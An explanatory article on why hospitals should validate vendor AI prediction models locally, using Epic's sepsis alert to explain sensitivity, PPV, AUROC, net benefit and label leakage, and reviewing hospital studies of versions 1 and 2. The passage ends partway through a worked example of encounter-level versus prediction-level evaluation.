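# Who should validate a vendor's AI model at the site where it is deployed

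## What does it mean to validate a model at the site where it runs?

Local validation tests a prediction model on the patients, records and working routines of the organisation that plans to use it, usually a hospital. A software company typically trains a model on the records of a few hospitals and sells it to many others. Each buyer has its own laboratory, record-keeping habits and mix of patients, so someone has to check whether the model works there.

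The developer, or vendor, builds the model and supplies it to others, and the deployer uses it at a site. Each has something the other lacks. The developer knows how it built the model and from which records, while a deployer such as a hospital has the new patients, learns what happened to them, and knows what its nurses do when a warning appears. Who should do the testing became a pressing question in 2021, when University of Michigan researchers examined a sepsis alert that hundreds of US hospitals were already running. They found it "substantially worse" than its vendor had reported, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The same question arises outside medicine whenever an organisation uses another organisation's model.

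### Sepsis and the sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body reacts so strongly to an infection that it damages its own organs. WHO's fact sheet *Sepsis* (2024) estimates 48.9 million cases and 11 million deaths worldwide, about a fifth of all deaths. Treatment is mainly antibiotics or other antimicrobials, intravenous fluids and sometimes drugs that raise blood pressure, and it works best when it starts early. Starting early is difficult because the common signs (fever, a fast heart rate, rapid breathing, confusion) also fit many other illnesses.

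The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which writes international treatment guidelines, recommends that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients. When sepsis is probable or definite, or when the patient may be in septic shock, it recommends antimicrobials ideally within an hour. When sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, it suggests a quick investigation first, with treatment inside three hours if the concern persists. The panel rated the evidence for screening as moderate and the evidence for these time limits as very low. It also suggests withholding antimicrobials from patients who are unlikely to have an infection, so an alarm about the wrong patient does some harm. A missed case may be fatal, but Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) write in *From Algorithm to Bedside* that false sepsis alerts take up nursing time, lead to needless antibiotics and make staff stop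 paying attention.

A sepsis alert automates the screening. The model runs inside the electronic health record, the software in which staff enter vital signs, test results and drug orders. Epic Systems, a US company that sells such software, released its first sepsis model in 2018 and a redesigned version in 2022. Both score every emergency and hospitalised patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The first version used demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a test in two Houston emergency departments.

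Most of these scores trigger no alert. When one reaches a threshold set by the hospital, a message in the record prompts the clinician to consider treating for sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second version at three hospitals around Boston. They write that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, and that health systems then choose their own after testing. The scores only rank patients by risk, so a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis. The Boston hospitals were running the model silently at the time, scoring live patients without showing the scores to clinical teams. A silent run lets a hospital count the alerts the model would have triggered before clinicians have to respond to any.

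### One thousand admissions

To illustrate the usual performance measures, suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, 70 of whom develop sepsis, and uses a sepsis alert with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 42 | 93 | 135 |
| No alert | 28 | 837 | 865 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 42 of 70. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 837 of 930. Both start from the patient's outcome, which a nurse looking at a new alert doesn't yet know. She needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition. Here it is 42 of 135, or 31%, which means a little over two false alerts for every true one.

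Results at real hospitals have been worse than in the example. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each of four US health systems so that sensitivity was 60%, and found specificities from 83% to 96% and PPVs from 13% to 26%. Tuttle and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, both close to the example, yet their PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one, mainly because only 3.3% of their hospitalisations involved sepsis. With 7%, as in the example, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of about 27%. A PPV measured at one hospital therefore cannot be applied to another without checking how common the condition is in each.

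Moving the threshold changes everything in the table except the bottom row. If the hospital lowers it, the system will flag some of the 28 patients with sepsis it missed, along with some of the 837 patients without sepsis it correctly did not flag. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all possible thresholds. Pairing each of the 70 patients with sepsis with each of the 930 without gives 65,100 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0. Since the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a hospital cannot use it to work out how many alerts to expect at its chosen threshold.

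The AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates observed. If a model gave the 1,000 patients an average risk of 14%, it would be predicting 140 cases where 70 occurred, yet it could still rank every patient correctly. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) notes that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged. Its worked example is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, the model had a high AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted. Doctors who operate above a fixed level of risk would have undertreated some of those women.

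The table counts each admission once, which researchers call encounter-level evaluation. But a model that runs every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day. In prediction-level evaluation, each score is judged by whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours. The two methods can produce quite different results for the same model and the same patients, so a performance figure means little unless the reader knows which method was used.

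### Three questions inside the word "validated"

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that calling a model validated because someone ran a study with that label is "unhelpful and arguably misleading", since it suggests that the model met some agreed standard and even that it is approved for use. Part of the problem is that "validated" can mean three different things: that the score separates cases from non-cases, that the alerts suit the ward that receives them, or that patients do better.

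The AUROC measures separation, and a hospital can check it on old records without disturbing anyone. Many studies go no further. Van Calster and colleagues say in their 2024 overview that no AUROC value is enough to make a model useful, and that even good separation and calibration together do not justify using it for decisions.

Whether the alerts suit a ward depends on how many false ones the staff will accept for each patient correctly flagged. A measure called net benefit captures this trade-off. Suppose the staff would accept up to nine needless checks to find one patient with sepsis. Each false alert then counts as a ninth of a true one, so the net benefit in the example is 42 minus a ninth of 93, or about 32 per 1,000 admissions. Having no alert scores zero, and flagging every patient scores 70 minus a ninth of 930, or about minus 33, so the alert is worth having. If the staff would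 accept only two needless checks per patient found, each false alert counts as half. The same model then scores 42 minus 46.5, or minus 4.5, and the hospital would do better without it. This is why the 2024 overview insists on a threshold based on medical reasons and warns against the common statistical shortcut of choosing the score at which sensitivity plus specificity is highest. The shortcut assumes that sensitivity and specificity matter equally, which is almost never true in medicine. In the example, it would make one missed case weigh as much as about 13 false alarms, only because non-cases outnumber cases by about 13 to one, regardless of what the staff think of the trade-off.

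Net benefit still counts every true alert in full, which overstates the alert's value. If doctors had already ordered antibiotics for 30 of the 42 patients before the message appeared, the alert could have changed treatment for 12 at most. Abdelqader and colleagues describe other ways in which a sound model fails in use. The message may come too late, come so often that staff stop noticing it, or point to a risk that nobody can act on. Only a comparison of care with and without the alert can show whether patients do better, and such evidence is scarce. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, note that good AUROCs in models built on health records have not often led to measurable gains in care, cost or fairness. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From bedside to bench*, make the same point about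 statistical performance in general, and argue that developers should decide what action a prediction is meant to trigger before they build anything.

### Who usually does which test

The developer first tests the model through internal validation, using patients from the same population that supplied the training data, for instance by holding back part of the records. This guards against a model that has only fitted the quirks of its training set. It reveals little about how the model will perform at other hospitals, and Collins and colleagues warn that performance often drops sharply in new data, even from the same population.

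Statisticians define external validation as testing a model on patients from another place or a later period than the training data. University researchers do much of the published work, though a vendor can do it too. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian Directorate of Health, instead defines external validation as validation by an independent party. A vendor that tests its own model at a hospital outside the training set meets the first definition but not the second, so a buyer who sees the term in a brochure should ask who ran the test as well as where.

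Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that even good results from tens of locations would not guarantee good results at one more. They call a single external study a snapshot and recommend that a hospital validate any model locally before adopting it.

The deployer normally validates the model on site, with help from the developer. The MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, divides the work in its guidance for British health services, *Planning for local validation and integrating a digital technology*. Developers are legally required to deliver a product with defined performance levels. The adopting service then checks that the product reaches those levels on the service's own data and within its own workflow, for example on past records and in a silent run. The regulator calls this check essential,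 but it is best practice, not law. Helsedirektoratet likewise warns that a CE mark, which shows that a product conforms to European rules, does not mean that the system will perform well on a given hospital's patients and equipment. It allows a lighter test if a similar institution with the same equipment and clinical protocols has already validated the system.

Monitoring comes after launch. Performance can drift as patients, laboratory equipment or clinical practice change, and the hospital is usually the only party that sees both the scores and the outcomes as they come in. Abdelqader and colleagues say that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

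Many people who act on the alerts do not know that their institution is responsible for any of this. According to *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a qualitative study from the European CAIDX network, most physicians see themselves as users and do not want to check a tool's reliability, and many assume that the hospital or the manufacturer has already checked it.

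### What the buyer of a proprietary model cannot see

The owner of a proprietary model controls its code and the details of how it works, and sells others the right to run it. The buyer sees the scores, but beyond that depends largely on what the vendor chooses to document. In March 2021, Lu and colleagues checked the customer documentation for 12 of Epic's most widely adopted models, including the sepsis model, against 220 items from 15 published reporting guidelines. The median document supplied 39% of the items that applied to it. Every document gave an AUROC, but only 67% gave a PPV and 42% a sensitivity. None gave a confidence interval or any other measure of uncertainty, and fewer than one in ten listed the model's coefficients or most predictive features, or warned users when to stop relying on it. A hospital could learn from such a document how well the model had ranked patients elsewhere,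 but often could not have filled in the table above.

Epic responded to the Michigan study, Fierce Healthcare reported, by saying that administrators at customer hospitals can see the full formula and its inputs, and that accuracy figures are on its customer website. So "black box" overstates how opaque the first sepsis model is, at least to those administrators. Outsiders had less access. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) quoted the Michigan researchers' complaint that vendors' performance documents are confidential and have not been peer-reviewed. Seeing the formula also helps less with the second version, which combines many decision trees over 66 features and has no short equation for a doctor to read.

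Vendors often keep a model's logic secret for commercial reasons, so Helsedirektoratet considers validation on an organisation's own data a key way to judge how well the model performs. Such validation does not require access to the model's internals. Every number in the table can be calculated from the model's scores, the times it produced them, and a reliable record of which patients developed sepsis and when. A hospital that runs the alert already has the scores and times, but has to work out the sepsis record from its own charts.

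## What did hospitals find when they tested the Epic sepsis alert themselves?

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, had licensed the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic described to customers as highly accurate. Karandeep Singh, a physician there, chaired the committee overseeing the hospital system's use of machine learning. He had become curious about how little vendors disclosed about their tools' performance, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. He and his colleagues used Michigan's own records to establish which patients had developed sepsis and when, then compared these cases with the model's scores. They described the result, published in June 2021, as the first independent validation of the model.

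Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each input, such as a temperature or whether the patient has had a certain drug, by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. A penalty keeps the weights small during training so that the model does not fit chance patterns in the training records. Epic trained version 1 on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, and the weights did not change afterwards. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals.

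In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh said the Epic sepsis score is the percent chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan raised an alert at a score of 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

### Where the 12% comes from

The Michigan researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They classified a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code and the patient showed two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. By this definition, 2,552 stays, or 7%, involved sepsis. In judging whether the model had detected sepsis, the researchers counted only the scores it produced before the patient met the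 criteria.

In the researchers' test, Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. It triggered alerts during 6,971 hospital stays and did not alert for 1,709 cases of sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

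Sensitivity was 33% (843 of 2,552 stays with sepsis), and specificity was 83% (29,775 of 35,903 stays without sepsis). There were 14 times as many stays without sepsis as with it, so false alerts on 17% of them came to 6,128 stays, compared with 843 stays with a correct alert. The positive predictive value was 12% (843 of 6,971), and 18% of all stays had an alert.

Staff who checked each patient once, at the first alert, would therefore have evaluated about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Singh gave the same figure in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation printed 15, which does not fit these counts. If staff had re-evaluated patients each time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would have evaluated 109 patients to find one case. That is a rate below 1%, whereas a score above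 6 is supposed to mean a more than 6% chance of sepsis within six hours. The extra two hours are unlikely to explain the difference, and the researchers did find the model poorly calibrated.

Anand Habib, a physician in San Francisco, described repeated false alerts for a patient whose fast-progressing lung disease made him breathless and raised his heart rate. Two or three times a day, the patient's record flagged him as possibly septic, and the nurses worried that they were failing him (MedCity News, *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find*).

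The researchers also compared the alert with what doctors were already doing. They counted antibiotics as timely if a patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The model missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, and about 60% of them received timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves roughly 680 who did not. The model thus flagged 183 of some 860 patients whose treatment was late, or about one in five. Press reports often give this share as 7%, which is actually the share of all patients with sepsis. The model produced 6,971 alerts, or 38 for each patient whose treatment it might have brought forward.

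### What Epic disputed, and who was right

Epic rejected the conclusions. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* gives the company's statement most fully. Epic called the study's set-up "hypothetical" and said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team, which visits patients who seem to be getting worse and can check a wider range of patients. It said attending physicians and nurses would need a higher threshold, and that every hospital had to tune the model before using it. Epic added that the model, running live, would probably have identified the 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

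Part of this is fair. The threshold is a local choice that depends on who receives the alert. The study was also hypothetical in that the researchers left out stays in which live alerts could have influenced care, so they counted the alerts clinicians would have seen. But the threshold was the one Michigan used, and Fierce Healthcare noted that it fell within the range Epic suggested.

The larger problem for Epic is that raising the threshold would have left the AUROC at 0.63, and the model already missed two-thirds of cases at a threshold of 6. Hospitals could not tune the model to rank patients better because its weights were fixed. Researchers quoted by EHRIntelligence, a health technology news site, tested higher thresholds and found fewer false positives, but also longer delays in detection and more missed cases than they considered acceptable.

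The two sides agree that the alert found 183 patients whose antibiotics would otherwise have been late, but they disagree about how much that figure matters. If staff would accept nine needless checks to find one patient, the net benefit measure from the previous section subtracts a ninth of the needless alerts from the useful ones. If every correct alert has value, the model scores 843 minus a ninth of 6,128, or about 160 over the 38,455 stays, which is slightly better than having no alert. If an alert has value only when antibiotics would otherwise have been late, the other 6,788 alerts all count as needless, and the score is 183 minus a ninth of 6,788, or about minus 570. The second calculation is probably too harsh, since a patient already on antibiotics may gain something from closer watching. Still, the alert did better than no alert at Michigan only if it helped patients whom doctors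 were already treating.

Singh said Epic's own analysis was not wrong, because Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes alone, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It had also set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told MedCity News that a model trained this way learns which patients a hospital will bill for sepsis. Such a model cannot learn much about the cases that clinicians overlook.

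So both AUROCs may be correct calculations of different things. A hospital that buys an alert to warn staff of sepsis before they notice it needs something closer to the Michigan calculation. Epic later moved in that direction by training version 2 on Sepsis-3, a consensus clinical definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

Different definitions may not explain the whole gap, because the patients and hospitals also differed. Epic pointed to a study by researchers at University of Colorado Health, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019). They found that version 1 of the model predicted sepsis "moderately accurately" in five hospitals and did better than the early warning score already in use there. That comparison is sensible because a hospital choosing an alert wants to know whether it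 beats the current one. However, the model did not run in those hospitals' emergency departments or on every ward, so the result covers only some of the settings where other hospitals used it.

Habib and two co-authors wrote the editorial that accompanied the Michigan paper, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (2021). According to Fierce Healthcare, they argued that a model that works in one place or period may fail in another, and that health systems should support data scientists who can check such models locally. They also warned that more complex models might make local checks impossible, which would leave developers responsible for publishing more or for sharing code and data. That worry seems overstated for the basic test, which needs no access to a model's internals, but it is more convincing when a model fails and the hospital wants to know why.

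Epic's defence leads to much the same advice. If every hospital must tune the model before relying on it, a hospital should not expect it to match the accuracy in Epic's documents on the first day.

### Scores from before treatment began

The 2021 study left open whether the alert came before doctors suspected sepsis. It excluded scores produced after the patient met the criteria for sepsis, but doctors often suspect it earlier than that. Suppose a doctor becomes worried at 2:00 and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. Version 1 uses antibiotic orders as an input, and at 2:15 the score passes 6. At 3:00 the patient meets the formal criteria. The study's method would count this as a correct prediction, 45 minutes ahead, although the doctor learned nothing from it.

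*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), by another Michigan team, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from cases like this. The team used 77,582 hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis, and kept the threshold at 6. They calculated performance three times, using fewer of the model's scores each time. The strictest calculation used only scores up to the first order for a blood culture, a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is), antibiotics or intravenous fluids.

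| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With every score included, the model appears to perform better than Epic reported. With only the scores from before treatment, it ranked patients no better than chance. Its PPV was then 5%, about what a hospital would get by picking patients at random, since 4.9% of them had sepsis. Researchers call this problem label leakage, which means the inputs contain traces of the outcome the model is meant to predict. Such traces were common here, because in 85% of the stays with sepsis a clinician had ordered at least one of the four items before the patient met the criteria.

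The drop could occur because the record holds less information earlier in a stay. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of treatment, against 79 when the criteria were met. To check whether this explained the drop, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its score fell from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment. Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Scarce data therefore explains some of the fall, and the Epic model's use of clinicians' behaviour probably explains much of the rest. Even with orders, version 1 scored only 0.02 higher than the simple model before the criteria were met.

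The strictest test may be a little too strict because it drops every score after the first of the four items. In nearly half of the cases that item was a lactate test, which a doctor may order without suspecting sepsis, so the test could exclude some useful warnings. The team also checked each item separately and found an AUROC of 0.53 for scores before a blood culture and 0.61 for scores before fluids. The blood culture result is barely above chance, and it is perhaps the fairest single figure because doctors tend to order cultures when they already suspect a serious infection.

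Michigan is one academic centre, and its data from 2018 and 2019 appear in both studies. In a 2026 study mainly of version 2, Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 in the background at Michigan and three other health systems. Using scores from before patients met Sepsis-3 criteria, they found AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, so version 1 reached the accuracy Epic had advertised at one system. Even so, PPVs were only 7% to 14% at thresholds that caught 60% of cases, and version 1 performed poorly when measured against clinicians' own recognition of sepsis.

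In response to the 2024 result, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and published findings of positive effects on patients. In 2021 the company had cited one such study, at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients in a sample of 11,500.

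Outcome studies are the right kind of evidence, and a weak model could still help if its alerts led a hospital to organise sepsis care better. But an association between using the model and better outcomes doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from any new training or staffing introduced with it. By contrast, a study by Burgin and others, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics with the model in use.

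### Two emergency departments in Houston

Most of the Michigan evidence came from admitted patients. Emergency departments see people earlier, when an alert might be most useful, and most of those people do not have sepsis. Harris Health, a public health system in Houston, ran version 1 in the emergency departments of its two hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, by Ostermayer and colleagues, covers all 145,885 adult visits there in 2023. The patients were 59% Hispanic and 26% Black, and most had low incomes. The threshold was again 6, which the researchers say Epic recommended.

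The model raised an alert in 7,183 visits, about 5%. In 550 of them, sepsis began within the next six hours, the window Epic recommended, which gives a PPV of 7.6% and a sensitivity of 14.7%. Over the whole hospital stay, the PPV was 31.4% and the sensitivity 41.5%, but these figures include alerts that came after sepsis had begun. Half of the alerts in patients with sepsis were late in this way, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

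The researchers simulated an alert that fired at random, and its specificity was 95.5%, slightly higher than the Epic alert's 95.3%. Any alert that stays silent for about 95% of patients will leave about 95% of the patients without sepsis unflagged, even if it cannot detect sepsis. A buyer who saw only the specificity might therefore be wrongly reassured.

The Houston study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which counts a case only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the alert was live throughout. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both, it could have helped create the case it then appeared to predict, making the model look more accurate than it was. The study also did not measure whether the alert improved or worsened patient outcomes.

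### Other scores sold with the same software

Epic supplies several other risk scores with its record system. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 outside studies of these scores, with more than 2.3 million patients, and compares the results with the figures in Epic's documents.

| Epic score | What it predicts | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC in outside tests | Lowest and highest result |
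|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Model, version 1 | Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Deterioration Index | Unplanned move to intensive care, or death | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned Readmission | Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | Death, usually within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Patient No-Show | Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

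Not every vendor figure was inflated, and the Deterioration Index performed on average almost exactly as Epic had said. But that average was a poor guide for some buyers, because the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven Yale New Haven hospitals. The index also gave many false alerts despite a good AUROC. At one threshold in the Yale study, it caught half of the patients who deteriorated, but only 6% of the patients it flagged did so. At a higher threshold, 14% of flagged patients deteriorated, but the index caught only 24% of those who did. In a Michigan study of 392 patients with COVID-19, about a quarter of whom deteriorated, 74% of the patients flagged at a still higher threshold deteriorated.

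Michigan researchers compared Epic's Deterioration Index with their own model in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* and noted that Epic had not made the index's structure, parameters or training procedure public. By contrast, the formula for NEWS, the early warning score developed by Britain's Royal College of Physicians, is public.

The gap for the End-of-Life Care Index is large, partly because two of the three studies included only cancer patients. Ranking people by risk is harder when nearly all of them are seriously ill. In the third study, of 215,731 people aged 65 or over, the AUROC was 0.82, which is closer to Epic's 0.89 but still below it.

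The pooled sepsis figure combines 11 sets of results that are not all independent. Nine come from a single study of networked hospitals, and the other two are the overlapping Michigan studies. The figure is still a fair summary of what hospitals had published by August 2025. Patel and colleagues add that hospitals may be less likely to publish unfavourable results, in which case the true average would be lower. Hospitals that find the vendor's figure accurate may also see little reason to write a paper about it, in which case the true average would be higher.

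### Version 1 after the studies

These results concern version 1 of the model, which Epic has since redesigned, so a hospital running version 2 cannot infer its own sensitivity or PPV from them. But version 1 remained in use after the unfavourable studies appeared and after version 2 came out in November 2022. Harris Health switched version 1 on across its system on 4 December 2022, almost 18 months after the Michigan study. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations were using version 2 for live sepsis prediction, while more than 100 were still using version 1.

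## Did the vendor's redesigned model make testing at each hospital unnecessary?

Testing at each hospital is still necessary, although version 2 is a much better model. In hospital results published in 2026, it ranked patients about as well as Epic had said it would, and it mostly kept that accuracy when researchers counted only the scores from before doctors had acted. But a hospital could not work out from Epic's figures how many alerts to expect, which score should trigger them, or how the model would perform on its own wards.

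### What Epic changed

Epic began work on version 2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Version 2 replaces version 1's weighted sum with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a patient, such as whether the heart rate is above a certain value, and the answers determine a small adjustment to the risk. The training program builds the trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by earlier ones, and the score combines all the adjustments. Trees can pick up combinations that a weighted sum misses. For example, a fast heart rate might count for more in a patient with a fever than in one who has just had an operation.

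Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic narrowed 900 candidate variables to 66 features, including vital signs, laboratory values, diagnoses, nursing assessments and the medicines a patient has received. Wong and colleagues write that version 1 probably performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as an input, and that version 2 addressed the earlier concerns about method. Since medicines are still among the inputs, a hospital has reason to check whether the scores still depend on what doctors have already done.

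Epic also replaced billing codes with the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of failing organs as well as cultures and antibiotics. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. The training records end in 2015, before the definition came out in 2016, but Epic did not release version 1 until 2018.

For buyers, the larger change is localisation, meaning that a hospital can retrain the model on its own records before using it. It can also run version 2 as Epic trained it, on data from three health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes localisation at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. Epic set the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The hospitals' staff matched each input to its equivalent in their own database, then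 trained the model on about 250,000 adult encounters from the first five months of 2023.

The 95 organisations running version 2 in August 2025, up from 78 in May, had 731 hospitals between them.

### How well it ranks patients

Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had just switched their live alerts from version 1 to version 2. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large academic hospital. Emory, in Atlanta, contributed six academic and community hospitals. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, contributed a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance. All four systems had first tuned the model on their own records.

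| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians first acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic had told the researchers to expect an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Michigan fell just short of that range, Oregon was within it, and the other two sites exceeded it. Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. The AUROC was 0.89 at Mass General Brigham and 0.86 at the three Tufts hospitals around Boston, which ran the model without tuning it. Outside tests of version 1 had averaged 0.65.

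The most encouraging results are perhaps those that use only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. With this restriction, the AUROC drops by no more than 0.03. In a similar test at Michigan, version 1 did no better than chance.

As in Houston, however, clinicians at all four systems could see the alerts, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues reply that the sepsis rate did not change after the switch, and that staff had already been receiving alerts from version 1. The result from Mass General Brigham strengthens their case because the model ran silently there for five and a half months, over 198,494 encounters, and could not have influenced anyone.

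The Mass General Brigham researchers also repeated the test of scores from before treatment. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC did not fall when they excluded scores recorded after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores recorded after the first lactate order. At the four systems in the other study, the lactate exclusion lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.02. The two teams may have handled patients who never had a lactate test differently in their analyses, and the patients left in the Mass General Brigham analysis may have been sicker on average, which makes ranking harder. A hospital that often orders lactate early should probably run this check itself.

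Epic advises customers to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't back yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up three in ten of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases there. At Emory, it catches about 54%. Few of the excluded patients could have had much warning anyway, but a hospital that reads "60% sensitivity" will not know what share of all its sepsis cases that represents unless it measures how fast its own laboratory returns blood counts.

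Tufts got a respectable AUROC without tuning, but none of the three teams ran the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, so their results do not show how much tuning adds.

### Which patients, and which definition of sepsis

One set of scores can produce several AUROCs, depending on the definition of sepsis. The Mass General Brigham researchers compared the same scores, for the same patients, with three definitions that American hospitals use. Sepsis-3 is common in research, SEP-1 is the basis of federal quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event is the national surveillance definition.

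| Definition | Encounters counted as sepsis | AUROC | PPV at the best-balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model has its highest AUROC under SEP-1, but not its highest PPV, because SEP-1 counts fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3. A hospital that judged the model against its SEP-1 quality reports would find that it ranks patients very well but, at that threshold, produces about 14 false alerts for every true one.

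The choice of patients matters as much. In the Mass General Brigham study, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Most of these patients were at very low risk, so a model can have a high AUROC by ranking them below patients with sepsis, without helping much with the difficult cases. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of all sepsis cases, the AUROC was 0.75. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 for scores calculated while patients were in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

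A hospital that wants an alert for its wards learns little from the headline figure of 0.89. Wong and colleagues saw a related pattern, with better results at sites where sepsis usually began early and in the emergency department.

### Judging stays or judging scores

Most of the figures so far are encounter-level, meaning the model is scored once per hospital stay. Nurses and doctors receive alerts one at a time, so prediction-level evaluation, which scores each prediction separately, is closer to what they experience. The two methods can give very different results, as the following example shows.

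Suppose the model scores a patient once an hour, and she develops sepsis in hour 30 of her stay. Her score is above the threshold in hours 2 to 5, while emergency staff are assessing her, and again in hours 28 and 29.

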